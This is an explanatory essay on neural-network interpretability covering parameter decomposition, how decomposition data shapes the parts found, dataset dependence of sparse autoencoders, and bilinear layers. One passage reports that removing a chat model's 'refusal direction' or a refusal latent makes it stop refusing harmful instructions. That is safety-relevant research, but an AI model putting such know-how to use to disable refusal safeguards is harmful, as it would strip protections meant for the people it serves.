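The importance term doesn't penalize a subcomponent for serving two unrelated purposes. One subcomponent with an importance of 1 at 100 tokens adds as much to that term as two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 at 50 of those tokens. In the frequency term, the single subcomponent adds 100 × log₂(101), or about 666, while the pair adds about 567. The frequency term therefore pushes training toward splitting the subcomponent if its two uses are separate.

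The analyst has to tune the coefficients, which balance accuracy against the number of parts. Braun and colleagues usually fix both reconstruction coefficients at 0.5 and adjust the others. They report that the importance coefficient is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition reproduces the network poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

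### Why unused parts must be removable in any combination

Parts count as unneeded only if every combination of them can be removed without changing the output. Testing only the removal of all of them together is not enough, because their effects can cancel. For example, if one part adds 1 to a word's score and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score. Both parts are therefore classed as needed.

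The requirement also rules out decompositions unrelated to how the network works. Braun and colleagues describe one that amounts to a lookup table. For every input in the sample, someone invents a set of weights that gives the right output on that input and labels it important only there. One further part, which the network supposedly never needs, is the difference between the real weights and the sum of the invented ones. The parts then sum to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them. Yet someone could build this decomposition knowing only the network's inputs and outputs, and it would not help with any new input.

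The lookup table passes the test when all the unneeded parts are removed, because this leaves exactly the weights made for the current input. It fails when only some are removed, because the leftover weights made for other inputs interfere with the output. A sparse dictionary of unlimited size has the same problem, but its loss contains no similar test.

The two-by-two identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, is a simple example. A correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one copying the horizontal direction and one copying the vertical, and most inputs need both. A false decomposition has four, which copy the directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and the importance network marks only the one nearest to the input's direction as necessary.

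One subcomponent then reproduces an input at 45 degrees exactly, where the correct decomposition needs two. Inputs between the four directions come back slightly wrong, but adding more directions can make this error arbitrarily small. The four subcomponents sum to twice the identity matrix, so the remainder must be minus the identity.

For the input at 45 degrees, removing all or none of the unneeded pieces gives the right answer. Removing only the remainder doubles the output, and removing only the three unneeded subcomponents makes it zero. Random masks produce results between these extremes, and the resulting errors raise the loss. Without random masks, the importance network could take over the matrix's computation by picking the right direction for each input.

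When the requirement holds, explanations of single inputs also combine. If one set of parts is enough for the first prompt and another is enough for the second, the two sets together must work on both prompts, because the parts that each prompt doesn't need are harmless to it. A researcher explaining a behaviour that appears in hundreds of prompts could gather the parts that each prompt needs and expect the whole set to work on all of them. This would be a considerable step towards independence of use. However, the 2026 language-model decomposition only partly meets the requirement, since a longer search for damaging masks still found combinations that badly disrupted the output.

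The requirement does not always produce a unique answer. Some networks contain backup mechanisms that take over when another mechanism fails. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can then count as important even though removing it would not change the output. If two mechanisms can each do the whole job, a decomposition could mark either one as needed and the other as removable, and the removal test would not favour either choice.

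### Five inputs in two dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on a small network that squeezes five inputs into two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has two rows and five columns. Each input is zero 95 per cent of the time, so two inputs are rarely nonzero at the same time. After training, the five columns point to the corners of a pentagon, as in the earlier example of superposition, and ReLU removes most of the interference between the features.

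As a matrix of rank two, *W* could be the sum of only two subcomponents, for example one for each row. Each row combines several inputs, though, so a single input would usually need both subcomponents. The alternative is to use five, one for each column:

*W* = *w*₁*e*₁ᵀ + *w*₂*e*₂ᵀ + *w*₃*e*₃ᵀ + *w*₄*e*₄ᵀ + *w*₅*e*₅ᵀ

Here *e*₁ reads only the first input, and *w*₁ is the corner of the pentagon that represents it. If only the third input is present, the other four subcomponents read exactly zero, and removing them doesn't change the result. Each of the five inputs appears in one example in twenty, so the column version needs 0.25 subcomponents per example on average, while the row version needs up to 0.45. The importance penalty is therefore lower with five subcomponents, even though two would be a shorter list.

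Given 20 subcomponents, the method found these five parts and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. Each of the five pointed in the same direction as a column of *W*, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths averaged 99.3 per cent of the columns' length. The attribution-based method had produced parts at about 90 per cent of the right length, because its simplicity penalty also shrank them.

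The researchers then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix between the two steps to test whether the method invents parts. The network now computed ReLU(*W*ᵀ*IWx* + *b*), which gives the same output as before. A dictionary could keep adding latents for ever finer directions through such a layer. The stochastic method again found five subcomponents for *W*, and two for the identity matrix, both active on almost every input. The attribution-based method failed to find the right parts in this network.

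The identity matrix passes on the same five features but has only two subcomponents, so the network never needs more than two. If there were five, each copying one corner of the pentagon, they would have to be scaled to 40 per cent of full strength for their sum to equal the identity matrix. The subcomponent for the third feature would then return only 40 per cent of that feature, and the network would need several of the others to supply the rest.

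The pair of subcomponents for the identity matrix isn't unique, so a second run could find a different, equally valid pair. The sum of each pair should be the same, which is why researchers try to group subcomponents that work together into larger components before comparing or interpreting them.

The split of *W* into five subcomponents depends on the inputs being sparse. If all five inputs were usually present, the column version would need five subcomponents on most examples and the row version only two. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the network on the same kind of data it was trained on. This is a natural choice, but the version the method selects depends on that data as well as on *W*.

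### A small language model

Other researchers had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but according to Braun and colleagues, nobody had used it on a whole language model. They used the adversarial method to decompose a four-layer transformer of 67 million weights that they had trained on part of the Pile. They left out the weights that convert tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, which make up more than half of the total. The remaining 28 million or so belong to 24 matrices, with four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer.

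The decomposition used the same text collection as the model's training. It ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 passages of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

Braun and colleagues gave the method 38,912 subcomponents and counted a subcomponent as used if its importance, averaged over the data, was above one in a million. Of these, 9,972 met that threshold. At a typical position in the text, about 205 had an importance above zero.

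| Layer | Offered | Used | Active per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average of 205 active subcomponents across 24 matrices is between eight and nine per matrix. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so an ordinary exact decomposition could need hundreds of pieces per matrix. If the importance values are accurate, the model uses only a small part of its weights at any one position.

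If all 24 matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, rebuilding them exactly would take at least 18,432 rank-one pieces, so the 9,972 used subcomponents can't account for all the weights. The rest must lie in the remainder and in subcomponents that the decomposition treats as unused. In the second layer, 848 subcomponents are used, while the ranks of the matrices could add up to 4,608.

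The remainder was small at the end of training, with an average squared entry of about 0.0000024. Its term in the loss still made up 24.0 of the final 24.6, because that term has a very large coefficient. The method divides the weights into parts that matter on the sample and a remainder that supposedly doesn't. Some of the remainder may be noise left over from training, but the model might also use some of it on kinds of text that are rare in the Pile.

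The parts can explain some behaviours that nobody specified beforehand, such as closing brackets. After the text "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Braun and colleagues selected the existing subcomponents that mattered for this prediction and removed those in the third layer's attention output at the last position. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the matching kind, which suggests that these subcomponents carry information about the bracket that opened the expression.

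A cross-layer transcoder would have kept the attention pattern fixed, so it could not have explained how the model found the opening bracket. Parameter decomposition treats attention matrices like any others, and its subcomponents can span several attention heads.

Braun and colleagues also tested whether parts made of real weights help with editing. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active mainly on the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction that one of these writes to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked on emoticons but had some side effects on other text.

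For comparison, Braun and colleagues trained small adjustments to the same matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. An adjustment trained on 10 examples disturbed the words around an emoticon less than the manual edit, but disturbed the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit needed no examples, which would be an advantage where they are hard to obtain. Braun and colleagues call the case cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. A behaviour chosen by someone who had not seen the subcomponents would have tested independence of use more strictly.

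## How the choice of data decides which parts are found

Someone who decomposes a network without naming a behaviour still has to run it on some inputs, the decomposition data. Sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition are both meant to find whatever matters on those inputs, so choosing different inputs can change which parts are found. A bicycle provides a simple example of how this happens.

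### A bicycle with two brakes

A bicycle's front and rear brakes each have a lever and a pad. Suppose a mechanic who knows nothing about brakes rides the bicycle in several situations, removing one part at a time and noting whether the ride changes. The mechanic then groups the parts that matter in exactly the same situations and calls each group a mechanism. Parameter decomposition similarly learns which subcomponents the network needs on which inputs, and researchers then group the ones needed together.

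In the table, "yes" means that removing the part changes the ride.

| Situation | Front lever | Front pad | Rear lever | Rear pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting on a flat road | No | No | No | No |
| Stopping with both brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping with the front brake alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the rider always stops with both brakes, the mechanic has only the first two rows. The four columns are then identical, so the mechanic finds one braking mechanism with four parts. If the rider also stops with the front brake alone, the mechanic finds two mechanisms, one for each wheel, although the bicycle hasn't changed.

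Adding situations can divide the parts further. If the front wheel is bent and rubs against its pad, removing the pad changes the ride but removing the lever does not, so the front brake splits into two groups. Under the mechanic's rule, a new situation can split a group but never join two, because parts that differ in one row of the table still differ when more rows are added. Testing every possible situation would give the finest grouping, which for a bicycle would probably be a list of single parts. Such a list would explain as little as a list of a network's individual weights.

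One unusual ride is enough to split a group under this rule. But the methods used on networks minimise a loss averaged over the sample, so a situation that occurs once in a million inputs has almost no influence. The parts they find therefore depend on how common each kind of input is, as well as on which kinds the sample contains.

### Decomposing a network for chosen inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) deliberately used this dependence in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Because fully decomposing a large model takes a lot of computing, they looked only for the subcomponents that process inputs the researcher chooses, which they call the target data. Their experiments also show how much the parts change with the data.

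Running ordinary parameter decomposition on the target data alone reproduces the network's output on that data but leaves the parts poorly defined. The activations from a narrow set of inputs point in only a few directions, and the loss is unaffected by what a subcomponent does in the others. Removing a subcomponent could therefore disrupt the network's output on unrelated text in unpredictable ways.

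Vigouroux and Sharkey avoid this by training on two streams of data. On the target stream, a small number of subcomponents must reproduce the output. The remainder Δ, the part of the weights the subcomponents leave out, can't be relied on to help, because an adversary can reduce it by any amount. The non-target stream is a sample of the network's original training data, and on this stream Δ always stays at full strength.

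Braun and colleagues penalised a large remainder, but the targeted method lets the remainder, Δ, hold most of the network. On both streams, the importance penalty applies to the subcomponents in use but not to Δ. Training therefore moves any mechanism used only for non-target text into Δ. It also pushes the remaining subcomponents to interfere with non-target text as little as possible.

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the method on the toy network with 100 inputs. Ordinary decomposition splits this network's first matrix into one part for each input. With inputs 5, 10 and 15 as the target and the other 97 left out, the targeted method found exactly the same three parts for those inputs. It needed about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and room for as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100.

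The result was different for the network that squeezes five inputs into two dimensions and passes them through an identity matrix. When the target was the second input alone, the method found one subcomponent in each matrix. The one in the identity matrix copied only the direction that represents the second input. If that direction were horizontal, for example, the subcomponent would turn the activation (3, 4) into (3, 0) instead of leaving it unchanged. This error never appears on the target data because every activation there is horizontal. When the target was the first three inputs, the activations pointed in several directions, and the method recovered the whole identity matrix.

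In the first network, the choice of data only determines which parts are found, much as the choice of product determines which stations on Cummins's assembly line are used. The identity matrix is more like the wall of the right atrium, because the choice of inputs changes where the part ends. A network can contain both kinds of part, so a stable result for one mechanism is weak evidence about the others.

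### Why two prompts gave 77 parts

Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied targeted decomposition to the four-layer language model that Braun and colleagues had decomposed in full. Their target was only two pieces of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". The targeted decomposition used 77 subcomponents. The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full-data decomposition, about 22 times as many.

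They attribute the difference mainly to merging. If two subcomponents in the same matrix are always active together and at the same strengths on the target data, a single subcomponent can replace both.

Suppose a matrix copies a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) unchanged, and later layers use *x* and *y* for different purposes. If the two numbers vary separately, the decomposition needs two subcomponents. Now suppose *y* is twice *x* on every input in the sample, so every activation has the form (*t*, 2*t*). One subcomponent that reads *x* and writes in the direction (1, 2) copies all of these activations exactly. The rest of the matrix maps each of them to zero, so removing any amount of it doesn't change the matrix's output on these inputs.

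The merged version passes the removal test and has a lower importance penalty because it uses one part instead of two. It fails only on inputs where *y* is not twice *x*, and the sample contains no such inputs. A subcomponent that read half of *y* would also work perfectly on this sample, so narrow data can leave a part undefined.

The comparison between 77 and 1,708 does not isolate the effect of the data, because other settings also differed. The importance coefficient ended at 0.001 in the targeted run and was 0.0002 in the full-data run. The exponent in the importance penalty fell to 1.0 in the targeted run and to 0.4 in the full-data run. Either difference could affect how many subcomponents remain in use. The targeted run had 1,920 subcomponents available, so a lack of capacity does not explain its low total. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that incomplete training and higher-rank mechanisms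 can produce differences even between two runs on the same data.

To check consistency, they decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition for both prompts. Of its 77 subcomponents, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt run.

| Where the match appeared | Subcomponents |
|---|---|
| "import numpy as" only | 18 |
| "import pandas as" only | 19 |
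| Both single-prompt runs | 32 |
| Neither | 8 |

Adding a second prompt therefore changed few of the parts, which counts in favour of the method, but the two prompts differ by only one word. Mechanisms that always work together on one prompt will usually work together on the other, so the second prompt gives little reason to separate them. In the bicycle example, this is like stopping a second time with both brakes, on a different road. Two prompts with less in common, such as a line of Python and a line of poetry, would be a harder test.

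Parts that depend on the data can still be real parts of the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same two prompts on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting those that convert between tokens and activations, and found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to the two completions stopped the model from producing "np" or "pd" and left its behaviour on other text almost unchanged. When they ran ordinary decomposition on the two prompts alone, each removal had large side effects on other text, so the non-target data had evidently helped to shape the parts too.

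They also swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most of its other predictions hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained for this swap, and they tried no other pairs, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents carry the two associations. It does not show that a broader sample would have produced the same subcomponents.

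### A decomposition for CSS

For a larger target, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose CSS, the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. They extracted CSS code from the Pile and deleted the comments so that the decomposition wouldn't pick up mechanisms for ordinary English. Preparing the data therefore included deciding which parts to exclude.

The decomposition used 1,638 of its 6,584 available subcomponents, compared with 9,972 of 38,912 in the full-data version. It reproduced the model's output at least as accurately and took about 7 per cent of the computing. Much of the saving in computing came from having fewer subcomponents available and from training for 50,000 steps instead of 400,000.

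They then ran the model with only those 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, its predictions stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on English and on every other programming language they tried. Given English text, the reduced model tended to predict "the" repeatedly. The subcomponents contain much of what the model needs for CSS but too little for the other languages they tried, although the decomposition may have missed some backup mechanisms.

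Some parts were surprisingly specific. One subcomponent in the last layer's MLP was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it made the model worse at CSS but barely changed its predictions for other languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that such subcomponents detect the CSS context as well as the surface pattern.

The method gives another reason to expect narrow parts. A subcomponent that handled indentation in both languages would add to the importance penalty on Python text, where Δ could handle it without adding to the penalty. The boundary between CSS indentation and other indentation may therefore partly reflect how the researchers divided the data into two streams. Comparing the 1,638 subcomponents one by one with the 9,972 from the full-data run would help test this. If the full-data run had a general indentation subcomponent, that would suggest the split came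 from the target.

### Whether choosing inputs means choosing a task

Vigouroux and Sharkey call their method "fundamentally unsupervised". The researcher supplies inputs, but no measure of success and no assumption about what the network does with them. The decomposition finds the parts that matter on those inputs, and the researcher then works out the task from the parts.

In circuit discovery, the choice of metric can hide some of the parts involved. The targeted method instead compares the network's complete output, so it can find parts that nobody was looking for. In the 12-layer model, for example, some subcomponents were active at the beginning of every line, a pattern not specific to numpy or pandas.

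A circuit analysis depends on both its prompts and its metric, and targeted decomposition removes only the metric. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" are almost identical, and each calls for one particular completion, so choosing them amounts to specifying a behaviour. Independence of procedure rules out prompts picked to bring out one behaviour, so these runs do not have it. The CSS run is harder to classify because someone chose CSS as the subject, but writing CSS involves many behaviours that nobody listed in advance.

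Vigouroux and Sharkey recommend choosing target data that split the parts of interest "at the desired granularity". This is sensible for a researcher with a particular question, but it means the researcher's purpose helps determine what counts as one part.

Their results are weaker evidence against decomposition on a broad sample. Independence of result only requires the parts to persist under reasonable changes in the data, and replacing the whole Pile with two lines of Python is not a reasonable change. A better test of Braun and colleagues' decomposition would be to repeat it on a different broad collection of text and check how well the subcomponents match. Researchers have already made roughly this comparison for sparse dictionaries.

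### The same dependence in dictionaries

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training tends to assign them where they reduce the average loss most. Suppose that giving a concept its own latent lowers the squared error by 10 whenever the concept appears. If the concept appears at one token in a thousand, the latent lowers the average error by 0.01. If it appears at one token in a million, the latent lowers the average error by only 0.00001, and training will probably use the latent for something else. The network may represent the concept in the same way in both cases.

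Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, reported an early example involving refusals. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small conversational model. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. Measured by variance explained, each reconstructed the kind of text it was trained on better than the other kind.

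| Dictionary trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| The Pile | 75.4 | 80.8 |

The parts in the two dictionaries differed much more than the gap of about six percentage points suggests. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between their activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model less likely to refuse. When Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction from each dictionary's latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single latent from the conversation dictionary.

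That single latent was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest match in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent references to harm in general, and was often active on words such as "bomb". The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the dictionary to learn a separate latent for them, whereas mentions of harmful things are common. They also tested the model on 100 harmful instructions after removing each latent's direction. Removing the direction from the conversation dictionary prevented refusals more effectively.

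They also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before it was trained for conversation. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of network for reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction, since a dictionary trained on the base model's activations on conversations did this better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile.

This also tests independence of use, because the researchers fixed the dictionaries before trying to explain a behaviour that neither was built for. The Pile dictionary did badly. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train a dictionary once and reuse it for any question, but concluded that this "now seems much less likely". Their evidence came from only one small model, one training run per dataset and an older autoencoder design. They thought a much larger dictionary trained on varied data might still work.

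Later work with a newer design on larger models supports the same conclusion. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using one layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than dictionaries of the same size from GemmaScope, a public collection trained on broad text.

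The latents chosen as examples also differed. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The GemmaScope examples, which were active on the same kind of text, included latents for the word "often", forms of the verb "get" and the articles "a" and "an". But the medical dictionary also had latents that were not specifically medical, such as one that responded to negation and another that responded to "lapse", as in "prolapse".

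The better reconstruction is to be expected, because only the medical dictionaries had an advantage on the test text. O'Neill and colleagues also matched the latents from the two sources. Some pointed in similar directions and others had no consistent counterpart, so the medical data did not produce an entirely new set of parts. Both dictionaries could accurately describe the same activations, with one dividing medical ideas finely and the other common words.

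O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should train dictionaries for particular domains instead of one general dictionary. Their results support this for studying medical reasoning. But domain-specific dictionaries don't escape task relativity, because someone has to choose the domain before any parts are found.

Data can also be too narrow for a dictionary. In a comment on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one contributor guessed that training a dictionary only on refusals would leave it with spare latents, which would end up representing niche combinations of features. In the targeted decomposition, narrow data had the opposite effect and reduced the number of parts. Results for one method are therefore a poor guide to how the other will respond to a change of data.

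### Features of the data and features of the network

If dictionaries vary this much with the data, some of their latents may describe patterns in the text that the network never uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) make this argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* by distinguishing features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's output, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

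In their example, a network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them independently. Every pair in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network makes no use of this. The activations still follow the curve, or a transformed version of it, because the network calculates them from the inputs. A dictionary trained on them could assign latents to different stretches of the curve. These latents might be easy to interpret, but they would describe how someone collected the data rather than how the network works.

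Real text contains far more regularities than any network can learn, so many of them probably appear in activations without affecting the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq infer that fully understanding a network's activations could be harder than understanding the network. Transcoders may not solve this problem. If a layer only rotates the plane, a transcoder could learn to map each stretch of the original curve to a stretch of the rotated one, and the rotation would not appear among its latents.

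Researchers can partly test for this by changing a latent and checking whether the output changes. The latents for Arabic script and refusal passed such tests, so they aren't mere patterns in the text. But a direction close to one the network uses will also affect the output, so a successful test does not show that the dictionary's boundary is in the right place. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument is not a proof, and present it as a reason to use information about the network's computations when looking for parts.

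Parameter decomposition does use this information, since it tests whether the network needs each piece of its weights. In the example of the curve, the method would not need a separate part for every stretch. But its divisions can still reflect patterns in the data rather than the structure of the network. When *y* was always twice *x* in the sample, the method produced one merged subcomponent, even though later layers used the two numbers separately. The problem is smaller than for dictionaries, because patterns in the data can only affect how the method divides the network's existing weights.

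Some dependence on data may also be desirable. A commenter on the post by Chughtai and Bushnaq points out that nobody can judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. An explanation based only on the weights could avoid depending on any particular dataset and still leave out information a safety researcher needs.

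### Whether the training data are a neutral choice

Defenders of decomposition have a good answer to much of this. They can agree that the parts depend on the data but deny that the analyst has to choose the data, because every trained network already has a training set. Braun and colleagues decomposed their language model on the same text collection they had used to train it. On this view, replacing that collection with CSS or medical questions departs from the proper sample, so we should expect the parts to change.

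This answer resembles the view, held by many philosophers, that the function of a biological part is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. The noise it makes didn't help them, so making noise isn't one of its functions, whatever an investigator wants to explain. Cummins rejected the idea that functions explain why a thing is there, but anyone who accepts that idea can identify functions without first choosing what to explain.

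Like natural selection, training shapes a system to suit particular conditions. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training data, so those data help explain why the weights are as they are. For example, the toy network with five inputs could store five features in two dimensions only because those features were rarely present together in training. Anyone who decomposed it on data in which the features were always present together would be studying it under conditions its weights do not suit.

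This defence is convincing for a network trained in one stage on one known collection, because the network's history gives a reason for using one sample rather than another. Most widely used language models are trained in several stages. A company first trains the model to predict a very large amount of text, then trains it on conversations, and often then rewards it for completing tasks. In that last stage, the model produces much of the text it learns from, so the data change as the model does.

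Suppose a model learns from 10 trillion tokens of general text and then 10 billion tokens of conversation. Conversation makes up about a thousandth of the decomposition data if the analyst samples in these proportions, and half if the analyst samples equally from each stage. Refusals would be about 500 times as common in the second sample, and a dictionary of limited size might learn a latent for them only from that sample. Both samples are faithful to the model's training history, and the model's weights are the same in either case.

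The refusal experiment shows that the choice of data can affect real results. Web text and conversations are both reasonable choices, because they correspond to two stages in the training of a chat model, yet the dictionaries trained on them divided up harmful requests differently. Kissane and colleagues used public stand-ins for Qwen's actual training data, as researchers outside a company usually have to, because few companies release their data.

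Using data from only the latest training stage would avoid weighing the stages against each other, but it would miss much of what the model learned earlier. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 strings using general text, but a sample of conversations would contain few such strings. Biologists face the same difficulty with feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. If they define function by selection, they have to decide whether to count the original use, the recent one or both.

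The most reasonable response is to combine data from every stage and include enough of each important kind of input to influence the result. This would probably have given the Pile dictionary a better latent for refusal. But an analyst who increases the share of an input because it is important is judging which behaviours matter. That judgement is much weaker than choosing a single task, and it may be harmless if the parts stay the same under any sensible mixture, but the refusal results are a reason to doubt that they will.

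Even a perfect record of the training data would not cover everything people want to explain. Safety researchers often ask what a network does on inputs unlike any it has seen, or when someone tries to mislead it. Training never selected for those behaviours, just as natural selection never preserved the heart for its noise, but a doctor listening for a faulty valve still needs an account of the heart that includes the noise. Parts chosen because they matter on the training data may not explain what the network does on unfamiliar or misleading inputs, which is one reason some researchers try to decompose the weights without using any data.

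## What a decomposition from the weights alone can and cannot avoid

A method that reads only the weights uses no data to find a network's parts, so an unrepresentative choice of text can't distort them. Most networks are hard to analyse this way because they apply a function such as ReLU between the weight matrices, and its effect depends on the input. Some researchers have therefore studied networks built without such functions. Even in these networks, an analyst has to decide which outputs matter and what units to measure them in.

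### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies its input *x* by two matrices, then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. If *w* and *v* are matching rows of the two matrices, one entry of the result is:

*y* = (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*)

A third matrix usually mixes these entries into the layer's outputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of terms such as *x*₁² and *x*₁*x*₂, each with a fixed coefficient. Such a sum is called a quadratic form, and a symmetric matrix *Q* can hold all its coefficients.

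Every symmetric matrix has eigenvectors, directions at right angles to one another that the matrix stretches or reverses but doesn't turn. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue, λ. If the eigenvectors *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on have length one, the output is:

*y* = λ₁(*q*₁·*x*)² + λ₂(*q*₂·*x*)² + …

Each term is a candidate part that takes the input's component along one direction, squares it and multiplies the result by a constant. The formula is exact for every input, and finding the terms takes only linear algebra on the weights.

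Few language models in use have such layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the default is still a gated layer, which has the same structure except that one of the two results first passes through a nonlinear function. Because of that function, a gated layer has no equivalent table of fixed coefficients.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found that leaving out the activation function reduces performance only slightly. In their small language models, the usual gated version needed 6 per cent fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss as the bilinear version. They also gradually removed the function from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, which raised its loss by about 0.05. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation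 Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers still perform worse in some settings, and proposes a different function meant to keep the readable structure. Anyone who converts a model before analysing it also has to show that the conversion preserved the mechanisms of interest.

### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues first analysed small networks that classify handwritten digits. For each digit, they decomposed the network's score for it. Only a few eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly detected signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

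By examining the weights, the researchers also found a fault that ordinary test images would hardly show. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image. Using the weights alone, the researchers designed a pattern for edge pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1 per cent of images. Adding this pattern to images made the network misclassify digits. A method that minimises average loss over the images would be unlikely to find this fault.

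In another test, they trained a bilinear network on a puzzle whose answer they knew. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" scores and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the picture of the 1. The final probabilities depend only on that difference, so the choice of which output to decompose followed from the network itself.

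A layer in the middle of a language model has no such obvious output. Pearce and colleagues used latents from sparse autoencoders instead. One latent was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made positive words more likely to follow. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation, though the researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

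The results depended heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Across five autoencoders trained on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last, the average correlation between a latent and its two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same in all five cases. So although the eigenvectors are computed from the weights, in a deep network the choice of which ones to compute still depends partly on the data.

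### One layer with two sets of parts

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how the parts depend on the output. Suppose the first output is *x*₁*x*₂ and the second is *x*₁² − *x*₂², which a bilinear layer can compute as (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

| Output | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalues | Result for the input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ | (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | ½ and −½ | 4 − 1 = 3 |
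| *x*₁² − *x*₂² | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and −1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

Explaining the first output yields two parts that read the diagonals, while explaining the second yields two that read the axes. The pairs have no part in common, so the division into parts depends on which output is being explained, just as the division of the heart depends on whether one is explaining pumping or timing. A later layer might use the sum of the two outputs, and explaining that sum requires a third pair of directions, about 13 degrees from the axes.

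Both analyses are exact and use no data. The full table of coefficients is the same whichever output someone wants to explain, but how the table divides into parts depends on the output.

Eigenvectors may also not be the right parts. The first output is most naturally described as *x*₁ multiplied by *x*₂, but each of its eigenvectors combines the two inputs. The method returns the diagonals because it requires a sum of squares along perpendicular directions. Pearce and colleagues expect this requirement to make the parts harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

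### Decomposing every output together

An analyst could try to avoid choosing an output by decomposing all of them at once. One option is to pool the eigenvectors of every output, but these overlap. The small layer would have four parts for two inputs, and an input along one diagonal would activate three of them. Another option is to find shared directions whose squares can be combined to give both outputs. In the example, *x*₁², *x*₂² and (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² are enough, because *x*₁*x*₂ is half of the third minus the first two. But the squares along any three different directions in the plane would also work, so the weights don't determine which set to use.

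Pearce and colleagues used a third option, a version of singular value decomposition. They wrote out each output's coefficients as a row of numbers, then found the combination of outputs with the largest coefficients overall, the next largest at right angles to it, and so on. Each combination has its own matrix *Q*, which they split into eigenvectors as before. In a digit network, the most important combination roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. They did not find these results much easier to interpret than those for single digits.

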